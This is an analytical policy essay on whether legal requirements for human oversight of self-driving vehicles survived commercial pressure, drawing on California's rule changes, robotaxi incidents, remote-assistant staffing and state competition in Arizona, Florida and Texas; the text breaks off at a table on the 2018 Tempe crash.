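# Do legal human-in-the-loop requirements survive commercial pressure? The record of self-driving vehicles and what it suggests for AI law

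## What a human requirement demands, and how one can end

A human requirement, usually called a human-in-the-loop mandate in policy debates, is a legal rule that a person must be present while an automated system operates, watch over it or be able to intervene. Self-driving vehicles offer a fairly long record of such rules. California's legislature first allowed self-driving cars on public roads in 2012, for testing and with a driver, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By July 2026, more than twenty states let companies deploy highly automated vehicles with no licensed driver inside, according to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table of state laws kept by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Five states in the table still required a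 licensed driver in the vehicle throughout.

The rule appears to have given way, and companies that would save a driver's wage had an obvious interest in ending it. But the vehicles also improved over those years, and some of the duties moved from a person in the driver's seat to a person at a desk. Newer laws on artificial intelligence contain a similar rule, the human oversight duty, which requires that a person be able to understand, check, override or stop an AI system, or review its decision. How long those duties are likely to last depends partly on whether commercial pressure weakened the vehicle rules or safety evidence made them unnecessary.

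### Levels of automation and human roles

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, by how the work is divided between person and machine. Levels 2 and 4 matter most for the law. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over whenever necessary. At Level 4 an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, also handles its own failures, for example by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, so nobody has to stand ready. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes the distinction as "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A Level 4 system may still work only in certain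 districts, at certain speeds or in good weather.

A level describes what a feature's designers intend, not how well the feature drives. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International notes that nobody can determine it by observation alone. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car could make the same left turn in the same way. In late 2024, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands Near the End of the Biden Administration* put Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature at Level 2, despite its name, because the company told drivers to pay attention. SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but many state legislatures wrote them into statute, typically by waiving the requirement for a licensed driver in Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. So the manufacturer's classification determines, at least initially, whether the human requirement applies.

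Human requirements call for people in different jobs. A safety driver ("test driver" in California law) is a trained person in the vehicle who watches the automated driving system (ADS) and can take over immediately. When the ADS is engaged and no safety driver is aboard, the vehicle is in driverless operation, and anyone with a duty toward it is elsewhere.

A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time from outside the vehicle, braking and steering over a wireless link, and can overrule the ADS. SAE does not count this as automation, since a human is driving. Remote driving also takes one person's full attention.

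A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal when the ADS meets something it cannot manage, while the ADS still does all the steering and braking. SAE gives two examples. In one, a vehicle reports that it cannot get past some roadworks, and the assistant draws it a new path. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. In both, the vehicle has already detected a problem. An assistant working this way can free a stuck car but offers little protection against a hazard that the ADS never detected, because the vehicle sends no request for help.

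The emergency contact has the smallest role, which is to answer when police or firefighters call about a vehicle. A 2024 California law requires companies to keep a dedicated phone line for these calls. The contact takes no part in the driving and usually learns of a problem after it has begun.

Older laws often use "remote operator" as a broad term for someone who monitors or communicates with a driverless vehicle. The term can cover anyone from a close supervisor to a help-desk worker, which is one reason California now has its own definitions of the remote roles. When a statute requires "a human", it is useful to ask which of these roles would satisfy it.

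### Who writes the rules in the United States

The federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and can require recalls. It does not approve models in advance. Instead, manufacturers certify their own compliance. The states license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Commercial trucking is the large exception to state control over driving, because another federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, regulates how trucking companies operate across state lines, including how long drivers may work. In October 2026 the Department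 of Transportation laid out a path for automated vehicles, including trucks, to expand beyond limited deployments, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*.

Preemption is the displacement of a state's or city's rule by a higher level of government. Once a federal vehicle standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. Where no federal standard exists, states may set their own. If a state has enacted nothing on the subject, driverless operation is probably legal there, since American law generally permits what it does not forbid. *Understanding AV Regulation* (Hockstad and Fisher, 2021) reached that conclusion but called the matter unsettled. If that is right, a human requirement exists only where lawmakers have enacted one and kept it in force.

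This division was easy to apply while every vehicle had a human driver. Then Google designed a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked NHTSA how the federal standards applied to it. The standards define the driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control, and Google's design had no such person. NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat as the driver "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" does the driving. In this car that was the software, which NHTSA classed as an item of motor vehicle equipment.

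The ruling covered only the facts Google had described and only the federal vehicle standards, which it could not rewrite. The brake standard requires a foot control to activate the brakes, and software cannot use one. Google would therefore still need either a new rule or an exemption, which is an agency's permission for a named party not to follow a rule that stays in force. NHTSA also held in the letter that a manufacturer could not certify a car that the agency had no procedure to test. It later abandoned that position (NHTSA, 2020), which removed one obstacle for vehicles without human controls.

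Still, the reasoning creates a problem for the old boundary. The federal government regulates equipment and the states regulate driving, but an ADS is equipment that drives. Congress has failed for years to resolve this. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, an earlier report, lists the federal-state division "as the roles of driver and vehicle merge" among the disagreements that had blocked legislation. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would treat the ADS as the driver, but those words are in brackets, which usually means that drafters have not settled them.

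Smith pointed out that existing federal standards do not set performance requirements for an ADS, which leaves states free to act, but that a federal standard for automated driving could arguably displace some state rules. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It is unclear whether such a standard would displace a state's requirement for a person in the car. A state could argue that staffing is not an "aspect of performance" of a vehicle. A company could answer that the state is regulating the driver, which is now a piece of equipment.

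### How a requirement ends or shrinks

Open repeal is only one way for a human requirement to go.

- Repeal deletes the rule for everyone. In 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement, which presupposes a human foot, for cars with higher levels of automation, as reported in Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.
- A planned phase-out puts the end date into the rule itself. Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle only for the first six months of a company's program, according to IIHS.
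- An exemption leaves the rule standing and lets a named party out of it. In 2020 NHTSA exempted Nuro, a maker of small delivery robots, from three federal vehicle standards.
- Preemption moves the decision to a higher government. Hockstad and Fisher counted at least 16 states, of the 32 with self-driving laws, that had barred their own cities from regulating the vehicles in certain ways.
- Redefinition keeps a human in the text and gives that human a weaker job. California's 2014 rules demanded a test driver, while its 2018 rules allowed driverless vehicles with a communication link to a remote operator.
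- Non-enforcement leaves the words intact and the violations unpunished. The nearest case is California's, where until April 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, and did so sparingly.

California is an imperfect example of non-enforcement, because the department did act against two companies and there is no sign that it ignored a missing safety driver. The example does show a weakness of design, since an agency may hesitate to use its only sanction if doing so would shut a company down.

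These routes can also work together. Kansas requires a licensed driver for the first twelve months, but not in a vehicle that lacks manual controls. Federal design standards determine whether a car may lack them. If federal regulators make such cars easier to certify, the Kansas requirement will cover fewer vehicles, even if Kansas doesn't change its law. More generally, a safety driver is of little use in a car with no brake pedal, so any state rule that relies on a safety driver also relies on federal rules that require the pedal.

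Requirements can also come back. California's April 2026 rules let the Department of Motor Vehicles order a company to put a test driver back in its vehicles under certain conditions.

### What counts as survival

A human requirement can end in many ways, so a test of whether one has survived should have three conditions: the rule is in force, it binds commercial operation, and the person it requires can still change the outcome. Checking only whether the law still requires a human would miss some of those endings.

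Checking the first condition mostly means reading the statute and looking for exemptions. The second condition rules out some apparent successes. In all five states that IIHS lists as still requiring a licensed driver in the vehicle (Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont), the law covers testing only. Such a law may keep commercial driverless service out of the state. But it has not yet applied to a company that carries paying passengers every day and loses money on each driver, so it is weak evidence of what happens in that situation.

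The third condition needs the most judgment, because the answer depends on the outcome in question. An alert safety driver can prevent a collision two seconds away. A remote assistant generally cannot, but can keep a stuck vehicle from blocking a fire engine for half an hour. An emergency contact can do neither directly. So when a legislature replaces a safety driver with a remote assistant, it ends a requirement that guarded against crashes and creates a different one that guards against obstruction. The original requirement has not survived just because both laws contain the word "operator", but human involvement has not been abolished either, since somebody still has to respond when the car gets stuck.

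### What the person costs

Suppose a person costs *w* dollars an hour, whether in the car or at a desk, and that one remote person watches *n* vehicles. The number *n* is the supervision ratio. An onboard driver costs *w* for each hour that a vehicle runs. A remote person costs *w/n*. The saving per vehicle-hour is therefore *w* − *w/n*, or *w*(1 − 1/*n*). With an illustrative wage of $25 the figures are:

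| Arrangement | Human cost per vehicle-hour | Saving against an onboard driver |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard driver | $25.00 | none |
| One remote person per vehicle | $25.00 | $0 |
| One remote person per 3 vehicles | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| One remote person per 20 vehicles | $1.25 | $23.75 |
| No person at all | $0 | $25.00 |

Moving the driver to a desk saves nothing by itself. If that person watches three vehicles, the company saves two thirds of the wage cost per vehicle, and at twenty vehicles it saves 95%. Removing the remote person then saves only another $1.25 per vehicle per hour. For a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running 16 hours a day, onboard drivers would cost about $146 million a year, and remote staff watching twenty vehicles each would cost about $7.3 million. Saving that $7.3 million is not trivial, but few companies would risk their relations with a regulator for it.

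A fixed legal cap on the number of vehicles per person gets more expensive as the technology improves, so the pressure to raise it should grow. If each vehicle needs help once an hour for three minutes, one person can serve at most twenty vehicles, with no slack for two calls at once. If better software makes calls rarer, one person can handle more vehicles, but the cap stays the same. A cap of three vehicles costs a company nothing while three is all that one person can handle. Once one person can handle twenty, the same cap costs $7.08 per vehicle-hour.

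The model leaves out the offices and reliable networks that remote staff need, and the possibility that they earn less than drivers. It understates the gain from an empty cab in long-distance trucking, because a truck with a driver aboard must stop when federal limits on working hours require the driver to rest. It also leaves out the seat and controls that a presence rule forces a company to keep, which the company might prefer to remove.

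Even so, the arithmetic suggests a hypothesis that the vehicle cases can test, which is that companies would fight hard against presence rules and low supervision ratios, and much less against light remote duties. One bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) fits this pattern. It would let Level 4 and Level 5 trucks run between states without a human driver, either on board or remote, and each of those roles occupies roughly one person per truck.

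Companies also have their own reasons to employ remote assistants, since a stranded robotaxi earns nothing and holds up traffic. When a law requires something firms would do anyway, its survival is weak evidence that law can withstand commercial pressure, much weaker than the survival of a rule that is expensive to follow.

Safety could also explain why presence rules fall, since vehicles need less human help as they improve. The two explanations differ mainly on timing. If safety evidence drives the change, the rules should end after that evidence arrives, and on similar evidence in different places. If cost drives it, they should end when companies are ready to operate, and soonest where companies have the most leverage. The comparison will never be clean, because the Congressional Research Service found no consensus in 2026 even on how to evaluate the safety of these vehicles. But it would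 clearly count against the cost hypothesis if, for example, companies spent heavily to escape a duty that cost them $1.25 an hour, or if legislatures kept requiring a safety driver until developers met a safety threshold fixed in advance.

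## California robotaxis: from test driver to remote assistant

California is a demanding test of whether a human-in-the-loop requirement survives commercial pressure, because companies there carry paying passengers in driverless cars and the state rewrote its rule as they grew. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025, according to the California Assembly. In 2014, each of those cars would have needed a trained person in the driver's seat, and companies could not have charged for the ride.

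### From the driver's seat to a communication link

The 2012 statute, Senate Bill 1298, allowed testing with a driver and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The department's rules for test drivers took effect in September 2014, according to California DMV's *California Code of Regulations*. An operator had to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take physical control at any time, which ruled out sleeping or reading the newspaper (Autoblog, 2014). Operators also had to take a defensive driving course, and companies had to log when and why anyone switched the automation off.

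Those rules covered testing only. In December 2015 the DMV published draft rules for public use, which would have required a licensed driver in every car. The draft would have barred Google's car, which had no steering wheel or pedals, from the company's home state, and Google objected publicly. NHTSA's letter of early 2016, which treated that car's software as its driver, did not bind California, but it probably made the state's position harder to defend. In March 2017 the DMV reversed itself and proposed to allow cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The final rules took effect on April 2, 2018.

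The department did this without changing its definition of a test driver. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a draft from between the two proposals, still described a person in the driver's seat who could take over "at any time", and so did the rules in force until 2026. The 2018 rules added a permit that required no test driver. Instead, a company needed a communication link between the car and a remote operator. The link carried the car's location and status and let the operator talk to passengers.

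The definitions in California DMV's *California Code of Regulations* described a test vehicle as one that needs a test driver or a remote operator to "continuously supervise" its driving. TechRadar's *Self-driving cars in California no longer require a human behind the wheel* went further, describing a human monitor who could take control immediately. But a link that reports a car's location and status does not by itself let an operator drive it, and the department had already moved the role away from driving and toward assistance while drafting the rules. California DMV (2018) recorded that it had deleted a requirement for remote operators to complete the same training as test drivers, and had added a requirement that they be available to help the police whenever a vehicle was operating.

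The timing suggests that California changed its rule more because companies were ready than because evidence showed the cars were safe. Passenger service in the state began in 2021, three years after the presence rule ended, so the state had no record of driverless commercial operation to rely on when it made the change. It also set no minimum distance that a company had to cover with a test driver before going without one. TechRadar noted that many of the companies had lobbied California for years to change its rules.

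The permits did let the department keep some control, however. At the peak, 58 companies had permission to test with a driver. Only six have received permission to test without one, and three to deploy driverless cars commercially. The numbers may be small because the department's review was strict, or just because few companies had a car that was ready.

### Crashes that left no time for a remote person

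In October 2021 a test vehicle belonging to Pony.ai, a developer of self-driving cars, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Small rounding errors had led its software to misjudge the car's position and shut down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. An attentive person with hands near the wheel might have taken over in time, but a remote operator would have had to notice the shutdown, understand the scene on a screen and steer over a wireless link in those 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, then reinstated it in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver be aboard. California thus again required a human in the car for one company, well before its rules listed that requirement as a separate sanction.

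Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, was a larger case. City officials had complained for months about driverless cars that stopped in traffic. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a slide deck from August, reported that these incidents lasted from minutes to hours. Officials also argued in the slides that eye contact, gestures and talking on the spot resolved problems much faster than calls to a company's remote staff. That month the California Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates robotaxi service, let Cruise carry paying passengers around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead of suspending Cruise's permit.

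On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged the person about 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless operation after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video of it before the dragging began. Cruise never got those permits back. General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, which did not resume carrying passengers.

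At 5 miles an hour, a car covers 20 feet in under three seconds. A safety driver who had just felt the impact would very probably have kept a foot on the brake. A remote assistant could have prevented the dragging only if they were already watching that car and told it to stay put before it moved. The crash illustrates the protection that California gave up in 2018, which no rule about remote staff would have replaced. It does not show that the change was bad overall, since safety drivers also make mistakes and a human driver started this chain of events.

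The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns. Despite a recent, widely reported injury, the bill dealt mostly with cars getting in the way. It required an emergency phone line and two-way voice communication, gave a remote human the ability to immobilize a car, and allowed emergency officials to order fleets out of an area. It also let the police issue a "notice of noncompliance" to a company whose car breaks a traffic law, though the notice has no specified penalty. The bill did not require companies to put a person back in ordinary robotaxis.

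### The blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road 1,593 times for at least two minutes each. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two long stops per car. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company.

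Waymo told the utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reported after a hearing that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

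The cause was partly a human check that worked as designed. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote person before it proceeds, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One request takes little effort, but when hundreds of cars reach dark signals at the same time, the requests pile up and each car waits its turn in the road.

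A simple condition describes when a queue like this keeps growing. Let *N* be the number of cars in the area, *r* the number of requests each car makes per hour, *t* the time one request takes, in hours, and *c* the number of assistants. The staff can keep up only if

*N* × *r* × *t* ≤ *c*

If all 800 cars were in the area at once, each request took one minute, and 70 assistants (roughly what Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later) handled only these requests, *r* could be at most 5.25, or about one request per car every eleven minutes. If a request took three minutes, the limit would fall to one every 34 minutes. A car crossing a district where the signals are out can reach several of them in ten minutes. The true numbers will differ, because the 800 cars came and went over eleven hours and the assistants also had other cities to serve. Still, the condition shows why a supervision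 ratio that is adequate on average can be inadequate in an emergency. A small staff can handle an ordinary day because cars run into trouble largely independently, but a blackout gives every car the same problem at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the staffing, but having cars wait for confirmation was also a design choice. Waymo has since updated the software so that cars handle dark signals better, so at least part of the remedy was to need the human less often. Cars that didn't wait for confirmation might have caused less obstruction that night, which is a reason to doubt that a human check always adds safety.

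In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith instead questioned whether a car that simply pauses for remote help has reached a minimal risk condition, the engineering term for the safe stop expected of a failing Level 4 system. He argued for a minimum standard that such a stop must meet. California's definition requires a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car standing in the middle of an intersection could arguably qualify. The question matters because the state waives the test driver only for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, so a car that needs a person before it can get out of the way has a weaker claim to the waiver.

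### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

The scale of Waymo's remote staffing became public in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half worked from two cities in the Philippines, and the rest from Arizona and Michigan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use overseas staff. Waymo's American staff include an emergency response team that deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks.

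Seventy assistants for 3,000 vehicles is about 43 vehicles per assistant. That overstates the load, because not every car is moving at once. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour on average. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be driving at any one time, or 23 per assistant. At either ratio, nobody is watching each car continuously. Using the earlier illustrative wage of $25 an hour, the assistants' wages cost about $1.10 per hour of driving, and probably less because half the staff are in the Philippines.

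Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving on the road. Remote assistants respond to requests for information from the automated system, which may use or reject their advice, according to a company letter quoted by Futurism. The closest thing to remote driving is a command that lets some American staff move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane. Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

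These figures come from Waymo, which had a reason to stress how little its people do, since critics were suggesting that workers abroad secretly drove the cars. But the economics would also predict low involvement. Low involvement also makes the blackout easier to understand, because a company that needs one assistant for every 23 moving cars on a normal day has no commercial reason to pay for the hundreds it might need on the worst day of the year.

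### The April 2026 rules

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted its largest revision since 2018, which also lifted a ban on heavy vehicles. For the first time the state separated remote drivers from remote assistants, with definitions in line with SAE's, under which only a remote driver does any of the driving. A remote assistant may also alert a car that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. The requirements in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* differ sharply by role:

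| Role | Individual state permit | Driving record | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Yes | Licensed for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drunk-driving conviction in ten years | Monitor the road and take over immediately |
| Remote driver | Yes | Same as a test driver | Perform assigned driving tasks, stop the car, follow emergency officials' instructions |
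| Remote assistant | No | A valid driver's license | Answer the types of request they have trained for, stop the car, follow emergency officials' instructions |

Both remote roles require training on the automated system, and the company must certify each person for each type of task. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* holds commercial robotaxi services to the same standards as test programs. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that reviewed the rules that a foreign driver's license counts. Waymo's Philippine operation can therefore continue, although a federal proposal would keep such work in the United States.

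The California DMV's August 2024 draft, also titled *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, was stricter than the final text. It would have required remote assistants to hold a state permit, have a clean driving record and be "actively monitoring the vehicle's operations". Each company would also have had to tell the department the maximum number of vehicles it assigned to one person and explain how it set that limit. The draft set no cap of its own (Lockridge, 2024, *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*), but the reported limit would have given regulators a number to question. The final text requires only an explanation of how the company decides how many assistants to have available.

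California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the department dropped the individual permit for remote assistants. Commenters had argued that individual permits exist to check driving records, and that an assistant does not drive. The department agreed, adding that assistants change jobs so often that individual permits would burden the industry unnecessarily. The point about driving records has some force, since a speeding ticket is weak evidence of how well someone can judge a camera image. Senator Markey's office took nearly the opposite view of remote assistance in general, arguing that a car with nobody at the wheel needs far more rigorous safeguards than one with a human backup. California's rules subject remote assistants to less scrutiny than test drivers.

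Waymo says it already reviews its assistants' driving histories and checks their criminal records, so the dropped permit would have partly duplicated the company's own checks. The main added burdens would have been paperwork and exposure to the regulator. Objecting in a public comment also takes little effort. This episode is therefore weaker evidence about commercial pressure than a fight over a more burdensome rule would be, though it does show the DMV was willing to trim requirements for human assistants when companies called them unnecessary.

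The strictest new duty, from July 1, 2026, is to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person answering must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Officials standing beside a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a voice device. The company must have staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs. In the blackout, one caller waited more than 100 times the new limit. But the rules set no deadline for answering help requests sent by the cars, so a repeat of the December queue would not by itself break the response-time rule if officials still got an answer within 30 seconds.

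### Where the test driver remains

The new rules also strengthen the test driver's role early in the process. Under the earlier rules, a company could go straight to driverless testing. It now has to complete 50,000 miles with a test driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can deploy an ordinary driverless car. A company that wants to extend driverless testing to a new area must first drive another 25,000 miles there with a test driver. It also has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Commenters objected to the breadth of that requirement, but the DMV rejected their concerns.

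Fifty thousand miles is still a modest requirement. At 15 miles an hour, it takes about 3,300 hours, or about $83,000 in wages at $25 an hour. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. It is enough to expose a system that fails often, but far too short to reveal much about fatal crashes, which are rare per mile. Companies may not charge passengers during testing, so the test driver is gone just when the wage would start to cut into revenue.

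The DMV also changed what the public can learn about human involvement. Companies used to file disengagement reports, which counted the times the automation failed or a test driver switched it off for safety. The reports covered testing but not commercial service, and the industry opposed extending them. The DMV dropped them, saying they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report system failures that made a test driver take over, along with hard braking during testing, miles driven and immobilizations.

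These are probably better measures of danger, because a cautious company no longer looks worse for intervening early. But the new reports measure remote assistance least, even though it is the human role driverless cars rely on most often. An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it away, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant and then continues on its own does not count, so many of the 1,593 stops in the blackout might not have counted either.

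The department also gained the power to put a human back in the vehicle. If a problem does not call for full suspension, it may cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a test driver or "support personnel" on board. It can restrict commercial service as well as testing, and can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company can have the restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. Onboard staff for the 1,000-vehicle fleet in the earlier example would cost about $400,000 a day, which makes this a serious penalty. It is also more usable than the DMV's options with Cruise in August 2023, when it had to either shut the company down or ask for voluntary cooperation. It is unclear how much protection an order would provide, because "support personnel" might not be able to drive.

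### The role that survived

California still requires test drivers, but only for testing, so the rule doesn't meet the condition that a requirement bind commercial operation. Companies now pass through a stage of testing with a driver, and the department may also require test drivers as a penalty.

The remote assistant is the test driver's commercial successor but has a weaker position in law. The training and license rules apply if a company is "utilizing" remote assistance, and the required communication link lets a car seek remote support "as applicable". The definition of a test vehicle no longer includes the phrase "continuously supervise". A manufacturer testing driverless cars must still continuously monitor each car's status and communication link, but it can do so with a "system and process", which need not be a person watching. If a company's software no longer needed advice, these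 provisions would not clearly require the company to employ remote assistants.

The company would still need a person who answers emergency officials within 30 seconds, knows what the car is doing, and can stop it or get it moved. This is the firmest human requirement left in California's light-vehicle rules. The role has more power than the mere emergency contact that many laws provide for. It can affect important outcomes, such as how long an ambulance carrying a patient is delayed, but it offers almost no protection against a collision.

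The 30-second hotline is also cheap for companies to keep and politically easy to defend. Fischer (2026) reported in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, and a California congressman introduced a bill with a national version of the hotline. So the part of California's rule most likely to spread is the part companies have the least reason to fight. The costly part, a trained person in every commercial car, had ended before the cars carried their first paying passenger.

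## Arizona, Florida and Texas: competing for self-driving companies

California took four years and several drafts to let companies remove the test driver. Arizona, Florida and Texas allowed it more readily, and the governors of Arizona and Florida presented their light rules as a reason for companies to come. Only Florida had a firm human-in-the-loop requirement to repeal, since Arizona's was weak from the start and Texas never enacted one.

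These were the main legal steps for cars that can drive themselves without a person ready to take over:

| Date | Step | Human the state required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Florida's first testing law | A person in the car who could intervene |
| August 2015 | Arizona's first executive order | A licensed person, in the car or elsewhere |
| 2016 | Florida's revised law | A licensed operator, in the car or elsewhere |
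| September 2017 | Texas Senate Bill 2205 | None |
| March 2018 | Arizona's second executive order | None |
| July 2019 | Florida House Bill 311 | None |
| September 2021 | Arizona House Bill 2813 | None, and no other traffic law may require one |
| May 2026 | Authorization under Texas Senate Bill 2807 | None, but the company needs the state's permission |

### Bidding for companies

Florida's 2012 law let companies test self-driving cars on public roads only with a person inside who could watch the system and intervene. In 2016 the legislature stopped limiting the cars to testing and no longer required the operator to be inside. House Bill 311 then dropped the requirement that fully autonomous vehicles have a licensed operator. Governor Ron DeSantis said the bill removed "unnecessary obstacles that hinder the development of autonomous vehicle technology", according to The Truth About Cars'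 *Florida Governor Signs Bill Allowing AVs Without Human Safety Drivers*. He thanked the sponsors for making Florida the country's most welcoming state for the vehicles.

The Florida law also exempted people in the driver's seat from the state's distracted-driving rules. The exemption makes sense in a car that needs no human driver, but a test car may have someone in that seat whose job is to watch the road.

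No company was running a commercial driverless taxi service in Florida in 2019, so the legislature had no local safety record to weigh, and there was no local robotaxi operator looking to save on wages. The state was trying to attract new companies, and the simple cost hypothesis leaves out that kind of commercial pressure.

Arizona had made its bid for self-driving companies four years earlier, in August 2015, when Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing on public roads. The Arizona Department of Transportation's page for a new oversight committee lists jobs, university research and public safety among his stated reasons. Phoenix New Times reported that the committee met only once or twice.

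The order required an employee, contractor or other authorized person with a driver's license to monitor and operate the vehicle, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, wrote in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that this person could be inside or outside the vehicle but had to direct its movement if necessary. Arizona did not ask companies to apply before they tested.

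In December 2016, Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a California testing permit. It argued that the cars did not count as autonomous because a person sat behind the wheel. California canceled the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona. On December 22, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that there were "no special permits or licensing required".

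Uber's cars had a safety driver in both states, so the move doesn't show that companies flee human requirements, though people often cite it as proof. The dispute was about the permit, which cost $150 and required Uber to report crashes and disengagements. Uber was evidently willing to move a fleet over a rule that added almost nothing to its wage costs, which is some evidence against the idea that companies fight mainly over labor costs. Uber later returned to California, and the NTSB listed San Francisco among the company's five test locations at the time of the 2018 crash in Tempe.

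In September 2016, nearly three months before Uber left, California circulated informal draft rules that no longer required a driver in every car, according to *Legal Landscape*, a review of state laws for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program. Uber's departure therefore did not cause the change, although competition between the states may have sped it up.

Waymo is the better example of a company that used the absence of a rule requiring a human in the car. Randazzo (2018) reported in *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* that by March 1, 2018, Waymo was already running cars in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel. California did not allow that until April. About 600 self-driving cars were then on Arizona's roads. The law was not the only attraction, since Smart Cities Dive noted in March 2018 that Arizona and California both offered good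 roads and mild weather. Permission alone did not decide where Waymo removed its drivers, since NTSB found in late 2019 that the company had still not begun driverless testing in California, despite having held a permit for months.

Ducey signed his second order on that same March 1. He said policies "must adapt to remain competitive in today's economy", according to Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order*. His staff also presented the order as a tightening, and on paper it was. A company running cars with nobody inside now had to state in writing that they met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely after a failure, and met the state's registration, licensing and insurance rules. But the company could file the statement up to 60 days after it started, and the transportation department had no process for checking it. The statement replaced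 Arizona's weak human requirement, and its conditions did not include a person able to direct the car from elsewhere.

### The crash in Tempe

Seventeen days later, at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in the Phoenix suburb of Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety driver sat in the driver's seat, and the system had been driving for 19 minutes.

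NTSB reconstructed what the system did from its recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
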